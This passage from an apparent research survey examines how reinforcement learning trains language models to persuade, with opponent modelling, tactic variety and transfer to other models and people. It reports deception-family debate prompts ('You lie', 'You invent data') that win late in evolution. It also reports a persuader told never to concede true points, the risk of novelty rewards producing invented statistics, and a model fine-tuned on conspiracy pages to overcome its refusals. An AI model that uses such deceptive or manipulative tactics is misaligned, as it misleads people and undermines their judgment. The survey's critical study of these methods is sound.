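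The labels themselves are loose. In an example that Han and colleagues annotate, the persuader grants that Bob's arguments in favour of productivity are valid and then asks him to consider the context. They mark this as preemptive rebuttal, although Bob has already made his case. They mark a list of harms, such as stress and burnout, as an appeal to evidence, although the argument cites no data. More appeals to evidence therefore need not mean more facts. (Whether a persuader's tactics are honest is a matter for "How rewarding persuasion produces manipulative argument".)

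The counts show that ToMAP favours different tactics, not that it uses a wider range of them. A persuader that opened every message with common ground would raise the count for that tactic but still be predictable.

### Larger models repeat themselves less

Some of the ability to vary an argument comes with model size. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You measured how similar in meaning a persuader's messages were at each turn, and found that larger models' messages grew less alike over a conversation. This measure reflects content better than ToMAP's overlap does, because paraphrases have similar meanings even when they share few words.

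Cheng and You treat the falling similarity between messages as a sign that larger models adapt what they disclose to the conversation, as the theory of Bayesian persuasion recommends. This is plausible, but a persuader that wandered off the subject would also produce less similar messages. The result also comes from ready-made models of different sizes, so it does not show how reinforcement learning affects how varied any one model's messages are.

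The tactics barely changed with model size. When Cheng and You had language models classify the messages, the three most common tactics were evidence, credibility and impact for both smaller and larger models. So the larger models seem to have found more to say while persuading in much the same way.

### Rewarding variety directly

A reward could also discourage a persuader from repeating itself. *PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tried this in conversations about motor insurance. The system has four helper models, which identify the customer's intent, the customer's mood, the important insurance terms and a suitable tactic. Reinforcement learning trains a selector to decide which helpers to consult at each turn, and a separate generator writes the reply. One of the selector's five main rewards penalises word overlap with the system's previous reply. Kirti and colleagues also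 have an ethical reason to avoid repetition, because they think a persuader should not apply repetitive pressure.

The effect on variety was negligible. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.991 with both ordinary fine-tuning and the full system. For the other three models, the two figures differed by at most 0.002. The measure has a maximum of 1, so it had almost no room to improve. The reward also influenced the writing only indirectly, because it trained the choice of helpers. Every test used the history of a recorded conversation, so the system never had to follow up its own earlier replies.

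Both this reward and ToMAP's penalty concern wording. No published reward for persuaders appears to encourage broader variety, although researchers have developed methods that do so for language models in general. *Forty Shades of Blue* and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) both make variety an explicit goal alongside quality. FlowRL, described in the survey on reward modelling, instead trains the model to match a distribution based on the rewards, so that two responses with nearly equal rewards keep nearly equal probabilities. In the earlier example, the persuader would keep using the argument about prices almost as often as the one about jobs.

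Applying such methods to persuasion could encourage fabrication, because an invented statistic is new content and could earn a reward for novelty unless something also checked the facts.

A simpler way to vary tactics is to give the persuader a list of them. Zeng et al. gave their policy 27 strategies, but it could still rely on only a few. A longer list can improve persuasion even without training. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 55% of simulated conversations with no list, 76% with the strategies from *Persuasion for Good*, and 83% with a richer set. Adding descriptions of the *Persuasion for Good* strategies, however, lowered success from 76% to 71%.

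Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, went further and kept whole families of tactics from competing with one another. In their method, DebateQD, two copies of a model read a story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge that has not seen the story. The method changes only the prompt that sets each debater's strategy, such as "You use statistics to win debates", and leaves the model's parameters fixed.

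The method starts with 35 prompts, five in each of seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, it discards the worse half of each family, and a language model writes variations on the remaining prompts. The exception is a control family of deliberately poor tactics, which keeps its worst prompts. Because prompts compete only within their own family, a successful family cannot replace the others.

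After 20 generations, the average distance in meaning between the evolved prompts was 0.366, compared with 0.296 for prompts a model had written from examples without competition. The evolved prompts also won more debates. The distances measure how varied the prompts were, not the arguments they produced. Isolating the contribution of the separate families would require a comparison with a version that evolved all the prompts together. Reedi and colleagues leave combining the method with reinforcement learning to future work.

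Protecting every family of prompts also protects the dishonest ones. The deception family began with prompts such as "You lie" and "You invent data". In the run that Reedi and colleagues plot, which used a seven-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, the rationality prompts led early on, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations.

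## Modelling what the opponent believes

The counterclaims kept ToMAP's arguments varied, but Han and colleagues also wanted them to help the persuader estimate which objections its opponent actually held, so that it could focus its few turns on those. The "ToM" in ToMAP stands for *theory of mind*, psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic test of the ability to model what someone else believes. A character called Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box without her seeing. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, it helps to realise that she wrongly believes the marble is still there.

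A persuader can use the same ability to choose its arguments. In Moore and colleagues' example of convincing someone to adopt a vegan diet, it helps to know whether the person cares about animal welfare or the environment, and how much time they spend cooking. Without this information, a persuader may spend its first turns on animal suffering when the real obstacle is a lack of time to cook. An *opponent model* is any component or learned habit that estimates what the persuadee believes, wants or objects to.

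### Listing the counterclaims

ToMAP's opponent model has two modules. The first, the counterclaim predictor, is the persuader with a different prompt. The prompt gives the opposite of the persuader's claim and calls for ten reasons why another debater might support it, strongest first. Each reason must be a single sentence that makes one argument and can be understood without the others. By default, the system uses three of them.

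The persuader produces this list from the claim alone, without using the conversation. To check that the list resembled what an opponent would say, Han and colleagues asked three persuadee models for their own reasons on the same topics. They converted every reason into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and paired the persuader's reasons with the most similar ones from each persuadee. The average similarity was about 74% for each persuadee.

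This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Han and colleagues give no baseline. Any two reasons for the same position will be fairly similar, so it is hard to say how much of the 74% comes from anticipating the opponent. The module also cannot add objections that come up during the conversation, so if the persuadee's main objection is missing from the list, the second module cannot score it.

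### Predicting how far the persuadee agrees

The second module estimates the persuadee's current agreement with each counterclaim. It works in three steps:

1. A text encoder called BGE-M3 converts the conversation so far into a vector, and does the same for the counterclaim.
2. The system joins the two vectors and passes them to a small classifier with about four million parameters.
3. The classifier picks one of the five possible answers, from "Disagree" to "Agree".

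With H for the conversation, q for the counterclaim, E for the encoder and M for the classifier, the predicted answer is

ŝ(H, q) = M(E(H) ‖ E(q))

where ‖ means that the two vectors are joined end to end. The module runs again before each of the persuader's turns, so its estimates can change as the conversation develops.

The classifier's training data came from the training run of the persuader that used plain reinforcement learning. At each stage of those conversations, Han and colleagues recorded the persuadee's answers about the main claim, the counterclaims and the opposite of each. The persuadee was always Qwen2.5-7B, so the classifier learned how that one model tends to answer. Some answers were much more common than others, so the researchers discarded examples until all five possible answers were equally common. This left 25,300 examples for training and 4,100 for testing.

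The counterclaims and scores then go into the persuader's prompt. In Han and colleagues' example, the persuader argues that the office of US vice-president has significant costs. The prompt lists three claims that Bob, the persuadee, might hold, with his predicted agreement:

- The vice-president takes over if the president dies, resigns or is unable to serve (7/8).
- The vice-president presides over the Senate and can break a tied vote (4/8).
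- The vice-president helps with executive duties and often represents the country at diplomatic or ceremonial events (8/8).

The classifier can give only five answers, so the scores out of eight presumably combine its predictions for a counterclaim and its opposite, as the balanced agreement score does. For example, "Agree" with a counterclaim and "Partly Disagree" with its opposite would give 7/8.

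In the opening exchange that Han and colleagues print on this topic, Bob says that the vice-president ensures a smooth transition of power and supports the president, which are the two counterclaims with high scores. He does not mention the Senate, and the counterclaim about it scores 4/8, the midpoint. In this case, the module may have done little more than identify which points Bob had already made.

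The prompt doesn't include instructions for using the scores. The persuader could argue against the objection Bob holds most firmly, since that is the main thing keeping him from agreeing, or the one he is unsure about, since it should be easier to change his mind there. The persuader has to learn which approach works during reinforcement learning.

However, the prompt tells the persuader not to accept any of the counterclaims, which is questionable when a counterclaim is true. For example, the vice-president is first in line for the presidency and can break a tie in the Senate. An honest opponent of the office would admit both facts and argue that someone else could do these jobs.

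### How accurate the predictions are

Han and colleagues compared the classifier with language models that read the same conversation and chose from the same five answers. The table gives the share of answers each method predicted exactly and its mean squared error, with the answers numbered from 0 to 4.

| Method | Exact matches (higher is better) | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
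| ToMAP's classifier | 59.6% | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 39.7% | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 21.7% | 3.86 |
| Random guessing | 20% | 4.0 |

The small model that serves as the persuader was hardly better than chance at predicting Qwen2.5-7B's answers, which is why ToMAP needs a separate classifier. The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence of which system understands people better, because the classifier was trained on 25,300 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, whereas GPT-4o had to guess the answers from the conversation.

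The classifier's mistakes are also larger than its accuracy might suggest. Since all five answers are equally common in the test set, always predicting "Neutral" would give a mean squared error of 2.0, not much worse than the classifier's 1.62 and better than GPT-4o's 2.27. The classifier is wrong about 40% of the time, so its average squared error when wrong is 1.62 / 0.404, or about 4, the same as missing by two steps each time, such as predicting "Agree" for a persuadee that is neutral.

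### What the information adds

ToMAP was clearly more persuasive than plain reinforcement learning against Qwen2.5-7B, the persuadee used in training. The table gives average agreement shifts, in points out of 100, across the three collections of topics. All the persuaders are based on Qwen2.5-3B.

| Persuader | Average agreement shift |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 |
| Untrained, with counterclaims and predicted attitudes | 8.2 |
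| Plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 |
| Trained with counterclaims only | 11.9 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 |
| ToMAP, with the information removed after training | 14.5 |
| Trained with the persuadee's true attitudes | 19.4 |

ToMAP's advantage over plain reinforcement learning is 4.5 points, or 31%. For persuaders based on Llama 3.2-3B, the average rose from 19.0 to 23.8, a gain of 25%. Han and colleagues' text gives a single figure of 26.14% for the whole experiment, but this does not match their results table. Including two persuadees not used in training, the table gives gains of 19.7% for the Qwen persuader and 11.9% for the Llama one. (The section "How trained persuaders do against other models and people" covers those persuadees.)

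Models that had not been trained to use the information gained little from it. It raised GPT-4o's average from 10.2 to 11.7 and Gemma-3-27B's from 11.9 to 13.3, but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1's. A prompt that only encouraged longer thinking raised GPT-4o's average slightly more, to 12.1.

Once trained, ToMAP depended on the information. Without it, the persuader's average fell to 14.5, about the same as with plain reinforcement learning. Removing the information also gave the persuader a prompt unlike those it had trained on, which may explain part of the drop.

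The persuader trained with counterclaims but no predicted attitudes did worse than the one trained with plain reinforcement learning, which is the most puzzling result. A list of objections might distract a persuader that cannot tell which ones matter, or lead it to raise doubts that the persuadee did not have. The difference could also be due to chance variation between training runs. Han and colleagues averaged three evaluation trials but report no repeated training runs. Their figure for plain reinforcement learning was 12.0 in the earlier version of the paper, and it has since changed by almost as much as the difference between the two persuaders.

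### Why a predictor that is often wrong may be enough

The persuader trained with true attitudes received the persuadee's actual answers about each counterclaim, but did only 0.2 points better than ToMAP. Han and colleagues conclude that their classifier estimates attitudes reliably. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the classifier being wrong 40% of the time, often by a wide margin, so the small difference may have another explanation.

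The persuader may need only a rough guide to the opponent's attitudes. With three turns and three counterclaims, it may just need to know which objection is most important. It also reads the conversation, so it can notice when one of the classifier's scores is wrong. Because it trained with the classifier's mistakes, it could also learn how far to rely on the scores. The true attitudes may not be perfectly reliable either, since a language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

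An earlier negotiation system shows that a rough opponent model can help. Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2021), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, trained a program to bargain over second-hand goods against seven types of opponent. The most aggressive type insisted on its price until the end, the most cooperative gradually compromised, and the rest fell in between. One part of the program guessed the opponent's type from the conversation. Another predicted how that type would reply to each possible move. The program then chose a move with probability proportional to

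π(a) × exp(V(a) / β)

where π(a) is the probability that ordinary reinforcement learning gave to move a, V(a) is the average value of the situations that the opponent's predicted replies would lead to, and β controls how strongly the predictions count. With a very large β, the program ignores them.

On average, the program identified the opponent's type correctly only 43.8% of the time, though random guessing would have been right about 14% of the time. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal still rose from 47% to 56%, and the program got better terms. In two sample conversations over items listed at $50, it agreed to pay a cooperative seller $43 and a competitive one $48.

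The seven types form a scale, so a wrong guess may often have been close enough to predict a similar reply. Yang and colleagues also made identification easier than it would be with people by inserting characteristic words into each type's messages. ToMAP's classifier makes larger mistakes, so the comparison makes the rough-guide explanation plausible but does not establish it.

The presence of ToMAP's scores may also matter more than their content. ToMAP's private plans grew longer during training than those of the other versions, so the scores may have helped by giving the persuader something to reason about. Shuffling the scores among the counterclaims would test this. If the agreement shift stayed near 19 points, the persuader could not be relying on the scores for information about its opponent. Han and colleagues do not report such a test.

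### Estimating the persuadee's personality

Zeng et al. estimate what kind of person the persuadee is rather than what they think about particular objections. They train their donation-seeking system on the conversations from *Persuasion for Good*, whose participants also completed questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits, moral attitudes and values, among other things.

The researchers represent each participant with 81 numbers. Twenty-five are measurements such as personality scores, and the other 56 represent seven categorical characteristics, each compressed into eight numbers. A small network learns to predict all 81 from the latest exchange and updates its prediction every turn. The policy that picks the persuasion strategy takes this prediction and the conversation as input. After the policy picks a strategy, the system normally retrieves a suitable sentence from the original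 conversations.

The reward is designed to favour commitments that last:

reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The last term is a penalty that targets the many people in these data who agreed to donate and then gave nothing. However, Zeng et al. also count people who did not agree to donate but did so anyway as having changed their minds. If the penalty follows the same definition, it would discourage some successful appeals. The penalty also treats unreliable people the same as those who sensibly reconsider a promise made under pressure.

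In simulated conversations, policies that used the personality estimate generally earned more reward than those that did not. Adding the change-of-mind penalty reduced withdrawals and slightly increased donations. But these outcomes are predictions from three small networks, which estimated agreement, donation and change of mind from the text of each conversation. On the human data, the networks explained only about 1.5% of the variation in agreement, 15.5% in donation and 6.3% in change of mind, and the figure for agreement was not significantly above zero. A policy trained on these predictions could learn to increase its predicted reward without raising more money.

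The simulated persuadee may also lack a stable personality to estimate. A language model, Mistral-7B, plays the persuadee by continuing the conversation, and Zeng et al. infer a personality from what it writes without assuming that this personality stays fixed. The estimate might still help by summarising the persuadee's latest message, even if it does not describe a personality. With real people, an accurate profile would also make it easier to single out those who are most susceptible, a risk discussed under "How rewarding persuasion produces manipulative argument".

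### Profiling a reviewer

RebuttalAgent writes its opponent model out in words. He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, built it to help researchers answer criticism from peer reviewers. *Dancing in Chains* appeared at ICLR in 2026. The system takes a review, one critical comment from it and the most relevant passages of the paper, and produces three pieces of text:

1. The *analysis* describes the reviewer's overall stance, attitude, main concern and expertise. It also classifies the comment as being about significance, methodology, experimental rigour or presentation.
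2. The *strategy* sets out how to answer this comment from this reviewer, for example by conceding a point or reframing it.
3. The *response* carries out the strategy, using evidence from the paper.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 70,000 examples written by stronger models. They left out comments that asked for new experiments so the model would not learn to invent results. They then trained it using GRPO, with rewards for correct format, good reasoning, a good response and avoiding stock phrases. A program checked the format, and the fine-tuned model itself graded the rest.

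RebuttalAgent is trained without any reviewer, real or simulated. Its profile of a reviewer earns reward if a fine-tuned grader rates it as accurate, whereas ToMAP's classifier was trained on the persuadee's own answers. If RebuttalAgent and the grader both misclassify a confused reviewer as hostile, nothing in the training corrects the error.

For evaluation, He and colleagues trained a separate model to grade responses from 0 to 10. RebuttalAgent averaged 9.42, compared with 7.96 for Qwen3-8B before training and 9.21 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A version without the reviewer analysis averaged 9.04, which suggests that the analysis helped. But a version described as having no "thinking" averaged 9.37. Elsewhere in the paper, "thinking" covers both the analysis and the strategy. If it does here too, removing both lowered the score less than removing the analysis alone, and the benefit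 of the analysis is doubtful.

Three experienced reviewers also rated responses to 100 comments without knowing which system had written them. RebuttalAgent averaged 9.57, compared with 9.26 for o3 and 8.50 for untrained Qwen3-8B. These results are favourable for the quality of the writing, but the raters had not made the criticisms themselves, so the ratings don't show whether a better profile changes a reviewer's mind.

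### Learning to ask

A persuader can also learn about its opponent by asking. In PROBE-RPO, about 80% of the trained persuader's opening messages contained an open question about the persuadee's concerns or constraints. These questions were much rarer later in the conversation, while concrete plans and requests for a commitment peaked in the middle. PROBE-RPO has no separate module that estimates the persuadee's beliefs, and the persuader never sees the answers to the three questions used to compute its process reward.

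*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* overstates the case when it presents this sequence as learned purely through reinforcement learning, without explicit instruction about the phases of a conversation. The first piece of strategic advice in the persuader's prompt is "Diagnose first", and the next instruction is to ask about concerns before arguing. The strategy score also rewards this. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the same prompt but no special training, followed a similar sequence.

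Training seems to have changed how the persuader used the answers. The untrained Qwen3-4B also made the persuadee somewhat more likely to say that the persuader understood its worries, and that score levelled off at about 0.3 on PROBE-RPO's scale from −1 to 1. But its scores for being persuasive and for making the persuadee more open stayed negative throughout. The trained persuader's three scores all rose to about 0.7 by the middle of the conversation. The untrained model offered far fewer concrete plans, the move most strongly linked to acceptance, and relied more on general assurances that the choice was the persuadee's.

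A persuader with a good opponent model should use different tactics for each of PersuArena's four kinds of resistance. The trained persuader's acceptance rate was 63.9% for identity threat, 60.0% for entrenched belief, 40.9% for autonomy resistance and 23.5% for ambivalent avoidance, where it did no better than Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates do not show whether the persuader recognised the differences between persuadees, because it might have produced all four with the same routine of asking a question, proposing a plan and requesting a commitment. The researchers report how its tactics changed from turn to turn, but not whether they changed with the kind of resistance.

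### Modelling minds or predicting answers

Whether any of these systems models a mind depends partly on what counts as modelling one. Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. An *associative* theory links cues to behaviour. For example, someone could predict where Sally will look for an object by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A *causal* theory treats beliefs and wishes as causes of behaviour, so it can also predict what would happen if they changed. Their term for using a causal theory to plan what to say is *planning theory of mind*.

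They designed a game to test for it. The persuader must get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five and has its own preferences. For example, the target might favour proposal C at first. Learning two of the missing effects would move it to A, which the persuader wants, but if it learned all nine it would choose B. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, and then reveal only the right facts.

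In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and always chose the proposal that best matched its preferences. Rhetoric had no effect on it. When the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. When this information was hidden and the persuader had to ask for it, o3's success rate fell to 6%, no better than revealing facts at random, while people succeeded in 29% of games. In these games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts per game, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, which is usually too many.

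Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people, who either played someone with assigned preferences or used their own preferences. The table gives success rates when the target's knowledge and preferences were hidden from the persuader.

| Target | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% |

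Against people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although neither of its leads in the table is statistically significant. It asked few questions, only 0.4 per game when the targets had assigned preferences. According to Moore and colleagues' reconstruction, the facts revealed in those games would have persuaded the rational program only 2% of the time.

People do not seem to have been easily fooled, since their choices were almost never worse, by their assigned preferences, than the program's would have been. But they volunteered what they cared about, and they may have been willing to pick the persuader's proposal when two seemed equally good, whereas the program always kept its first choice. Such cooperation leaves a persuader with much less to work out.

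Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of all the trials in the experiment with people's own preferences, so the result for o3 rests on only 23 games. They acknowledge that the failure against the program could come from poor planning or from an unusually uncommunicative target. o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models might pass the test. Even so, the experiments show that a model can persuade people without demonstrating the kind of planning the game requires.

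ToMAP resembles the version of the game in which the persuader can see the target's mental states, because its classifier estimates the persuadee's attitudes and the persuader does not have to discover them itself. The classifier learned only which answers tend to follow which conversations, so it cannot predict how Bob's view of the vice-president would change if he heard a particular argument. The persuader may have learned to predict some of these changes during training, but the agreement shift alone cannot distinguish that ability from a general habit of answering the highest-scoring objection.

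Yang and colleagues' negotiator comes closer to a causal model in one respect, because it predicts the opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing one. But it learned those replies from examples and represents the opponent only as one of seven types. PROBE-RPO gathers information by asking questions, as the successful human players did, but its training gave it a direct incentive to ask. None of these studies tested its trained persuader on a listener like Moore and colleagues' program, which rewards a question only if the persuader uses the answer correctly.

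## How trained persuaders do against other models and people

A persuader that succeeds against the model it trained with may have learned to argue well or only what works on that one model. Its training reward rises in either case, so testing it on other listeners helps show which it learned. Success with those listeners is called *transfer*.

### ToMAP against unfamiliar models

ToMAP's gains carried over to new topics. Han and colleagues trained their persuaders only on ChangeMyView topics, then tested them on ChangeMyView, on claims that Anthropic had gathered to measure persuasiveness, and on args.me, a collection of arguments from debating websites. Against the persuadee used in training, ToMAP raised Qwen2.5-3B's agreement shift by about 10 points on ChangeMyView, 10 on Anthropic's claims and 12 on args.me.

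The persuaders' results were less consistent with new persuadees. The table gives agreement shifts in points out of 100, averaged over the three collections. "Plain" means reinforcement learning without the opponent model. Han and colleagues tested only the Qwen-based persuaders on the last two models.

| Persuadee | Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | Plain | ToMAP | Llama 3.2-3B, untrained | Plain | ToMAP |
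|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.5 | 7.7 | 12.1 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 | – | – | – |

Plain training reduced the Qwen-based persuader's effect on Phi-4 by about a quarter, and the effect fell in all three collections. Phi-4's agreement started between 20 and 24 points, so it could still have risen a lot. Perhaps the persuader stopped using arguments that worked on Phi-4 because they worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B, as we would expect if it had learned one listener's weaknesses.

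But the same persuader gained 7.5 points against Llama 3.1, more than the 6.3 it gained against the model it had trained against. The Llama-based persuader, trained the same way against the same persuadee, gained between 9 and 10 points against each of the three models it faced. So what a persuader learns does not depend only on the persuadee it trains against. The starting model may matter, or the Qwen run may have been unlucky. Han and colleagues report only one training run for each persuader, so either explanation is possible.

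ToMAP's opponent model transferred less reliably than plain training did. It beat plain training in all six comparisons against the persuadee used in training, but in only seven of the twelve against Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. The Qwen-based version lost to plain training against Llama 3.1 in every collection.

A likely reason is that ToMAP's classifier learned to predict attitudes from Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The persuader has learned to rely on the classifier's estimates, which may be less accurate for Llama 3.1. Results for the two larger persuadees fit this explanation. ToMAP led plain training by 4.4 points against Qwen3-Next, which is from the same family as the training persuadee, and had no lead against GPT-4o-mini. Phi-4 fits less well, since ToMAP led there by 5.8 points, although most of that lead came from plain training's poor result. Han and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy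 only for Qwen2.5-7B. Measuring it on the other persuadees would test the explanation.

The choice of persuadee also affects how small persuaders compare with large ones. Across the three main persuadees, the three-billion-parameter Qwen-based ToMAP averaged 17.5 points, just ahead of the untrained Gemma-3-27B (17.3) and DeepSeek-R1 (17.0). On the two persuadees it had not trained against, it averaged 16.6, well behind Gemma's 19.9 and DeepSeek-R1's 19.8. The Llama-based version, also with three billion parameters, kept its lead over the larger models, averaging 24.6 on the same two persuadees.

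### Easy and difficult persuadees

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You trained Llama 3.2-3B to persuade Llama 3.1-8B and then tested it on two other models. Against Llama 3.1-8B, training increased its three-round gain by 0.17 points on the seven-point scale. Against Mistral-7B, the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with PPO and to 1.58 with GRPO. Against Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.80 to 0.86 with PPO and to 0.87 with GRPO.

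The persuader improved nearly twice as much against Mistral as against the model used in training. In one-round conversations, PPO added 0.24 points against Mistral and only 0.04 against the training persuadee. Cheng and You conclude that the persuader did not simply learn to exploit the persuadee it trained with. The Mistral result at least rules out the possibility that nothing it learned carries over to another model.

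However, Mistral is unusually easy to persuade. The untrained three-billion-parameter persuader shifted it by 1.21 points with a single message, while DeepSeek-R1 shifted Llama 3.1-8B by 0.23. Cheng and You's score also rises when a persuadee merely becomes more agreeable, which may explain some of the improvement against Mistral.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B were less encouraging, with an average improvement of less than a tenth of a point. On ChangeMyView claims, the trained versions did slightly worse over three rounds than the untrained one (0.65 and 0.66, compared with 0.69). Without margins of error, neither difference means much.

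The choice of persuadee can affect scores more than training does. After three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.81 points against Mistral, 1.06 against Qwen2.5-7B and 0.63 against Llama 3.3-70B. Reinforcement learning never changed a three-round average by more than 0.33. A persuasiveness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the persuadee.

### New models under the same rules

PROBE-RPO, from *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, transfers best. Its persuader trained only against Qwen3-14B. The researchers then ran 60 of the test scenarios with two other models as the persuadee, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the share of conversations that ended in full acceptance for each persuader.

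| Persuadee | PROBE-RPO | Qwen3-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 51.7% | 18.3% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 11.7% | 23.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 10.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% |

PROBE-RPO's persuader led against every persuadee, and no model did as well when arguing with a copy of itself. About 95% of the test scenarios involved high stakes, compared with 48% of those in training, and more of them took place between colleagues or acquaintances.

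Each figure comes from 60 conversations, one per scenario, so a measured rate of 45% is compatible with a true rate of about 33% to 58%. The lead also shrinks if conditional acceptances count as successes. PROBE-RPO and GPT-5.6 Luna then tie at 76.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

The comparison leaves out PROBE-RPO's starting model, Qwen3-4B. That model seldom won full acceptance from Qwen3-14B, but nobody tested it on the other two persuadees. The results therefore show that the trained persuader does well against those two, but not how much of its success is due to training.

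Another reason to expect good transfer here has little to do with persuading people. All three persuadees follow PersuArena's written decision procedure, and PROBE-RPO's persuader had learned to make the concrete plans and requests that satisfy it. This should work on any model that follows the procedure carefully, and a stronger model may follow it more carefully than Qwen3-14B did. A person who is undecided about an operation or a job has no such procedure.

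The models also played the same hidden profiles differently. When characters saw their position as part of who they were, PROBE-RPO won acceptance in 13 of 20 scenarios with Qwen3-14B but in 6 of 20 with Claude Haiku 4.5. When characters were torn between competing wishes, it won acceptance in 1 of 8 with Qwen3-14B and 4 of 8 with Claude. The second comparison is too small to rely on, but together they show that a low acceptance rate for one kind of resistance may reflect the model playing the character more than the kind of person being played.

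### From simulated residents to people

None of these three projects tested its trained persuader on people. Human experts checked ToMAP's persuadee, and participants checked Cheng and You's, by reading finished conversations. The PROBE-RPO paper lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. Lewis and colleagues' work on bargaining agents comes closer to such a test. Training against a simulated partner got their agents better deals in simulation but slightly lower scores with people.

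Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, tested a different kind of system on simulated residents and people. In their scenario, a fire department operator must persuade residents of a small town to leave as a wildfire approaches. Some residents will not interrupt their work, and others need transport.

DiPS, short for Dialogue Policy Selection, chooses a persuasion style for each turn and leaves the writing to an ordinary language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each turn has three steps:

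1. A text encoder converts the resident's recent messages into a vector, h.
2. A learned function, Q(h, z), estimates how likely each style, z, is to lead to an evacuation.
3. The system picks the style with the highest value and adds examples of it to the language model's prompt.

Zhang and colleagues trained Q on recorded conversations from an earlier study, in which people acted as operators and experimenters played the residents by choosing from recorded lines. The final turn of a successful conversation received a reward of 1, and every other turn received 0. Because the system could not try new choices, they used *implicit Q-learning*, which learns only from choices that appear in the data and so avoids overrating combinations that nobody tried. DiPS can change style at every turn, although each conversation in its training data uses a single style throughout.

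The researchers compared DiPS with the same language model given only a short prompt, and with a version that retrieved examples from all successful operators without choosing a style. In the human test, each participant picked a resident to play, talked to all three operators in random order and reported after each conversation whether the operator had convinced them. The table adds up the results for the nine residents who appear in both tests.

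| Operator | Simulated residents who agreed | People playing residents who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| DiPS | 17 of 27 (63%) | 44 of 54 (81%) |
| Short prompt only | 22 of 27 (81%) | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| Retrieved examples, no style | 21 of 27 (78%) | 35 of 54 (65%) |

Zhang and colleagues average over characters instead of conversations, which gives 79%, 74% and 68% with people. DiPS comes first by either method, but it leads the short prompt by only two conversations, too few to show that learning to select a style helped.

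The change in ranking is more informative, because DiPS came last with simulated residents and first with people. A developer who tested only in simulation would probably have dropped it. For example, DiPS persuaded none of three simulated versions of Mary, a 77-year-old character who lives with a small dog and cannot drive, but it persuaded seven of eight people playing her. The version with retrieved examples persuaded all three simulated Marys and two of the eight people.

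After seeing the human results, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the simulated residents to resist more consistently. For example, the driver of a broken-down van full of elderly passengers now agreed only after hearing a concrete transport plan. DiPS then came first in simulation too, with 92% against 88% for the short prompt. This is weak support for the new simulator, because they had designed it to match the human results and had also given DiPS fuller descriptions of each style.

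In the human test, the automated operators struggled when residents departed from the expected script, a weakness that matters more than the choice of style. Human operators persuaded the van driver in 27 of 29 conversations in the earlier recordings, while the three automated operators together succeeded in 9 of 18 in the new study. A human operator immediately promised to send a vehicle. In one failed conversation, the language model kept telling the driver to evacuate, although the van had stopped and the passengers used walkers and wheelchairs. The comparison is not exact, because experimenters played the residents in the recordings and participants played them in the new study. But the automated operators' success rate also fell from between 77% and 84% to between 47% and 60% when participants departed from the script. Simulated residents that stay close to their written profiles would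 rarely depart from the script this way.

These participants were people, but they were in no danger and were not deciding about their own homes. Agreeing to leave cost them nothing.

### Learning from human reactions

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured changes in people's own opinions. They randomly assigned 835 US adults to five groups. Each participant rated ten political or social statements, such as one on whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and rated each again after reading a short text about it. One group read neutral texts, three read texts from successive versions of a trained model, and one read texts from GPT-4. All the models' texts took account of the reader's background and values.

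The trained model was Llama 3.1-8B in a version that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It went through three stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, because it still refused to write persuasive text.
2. They fine-tuned it on claims paired with persuasive arguments from Anthropic's collection.
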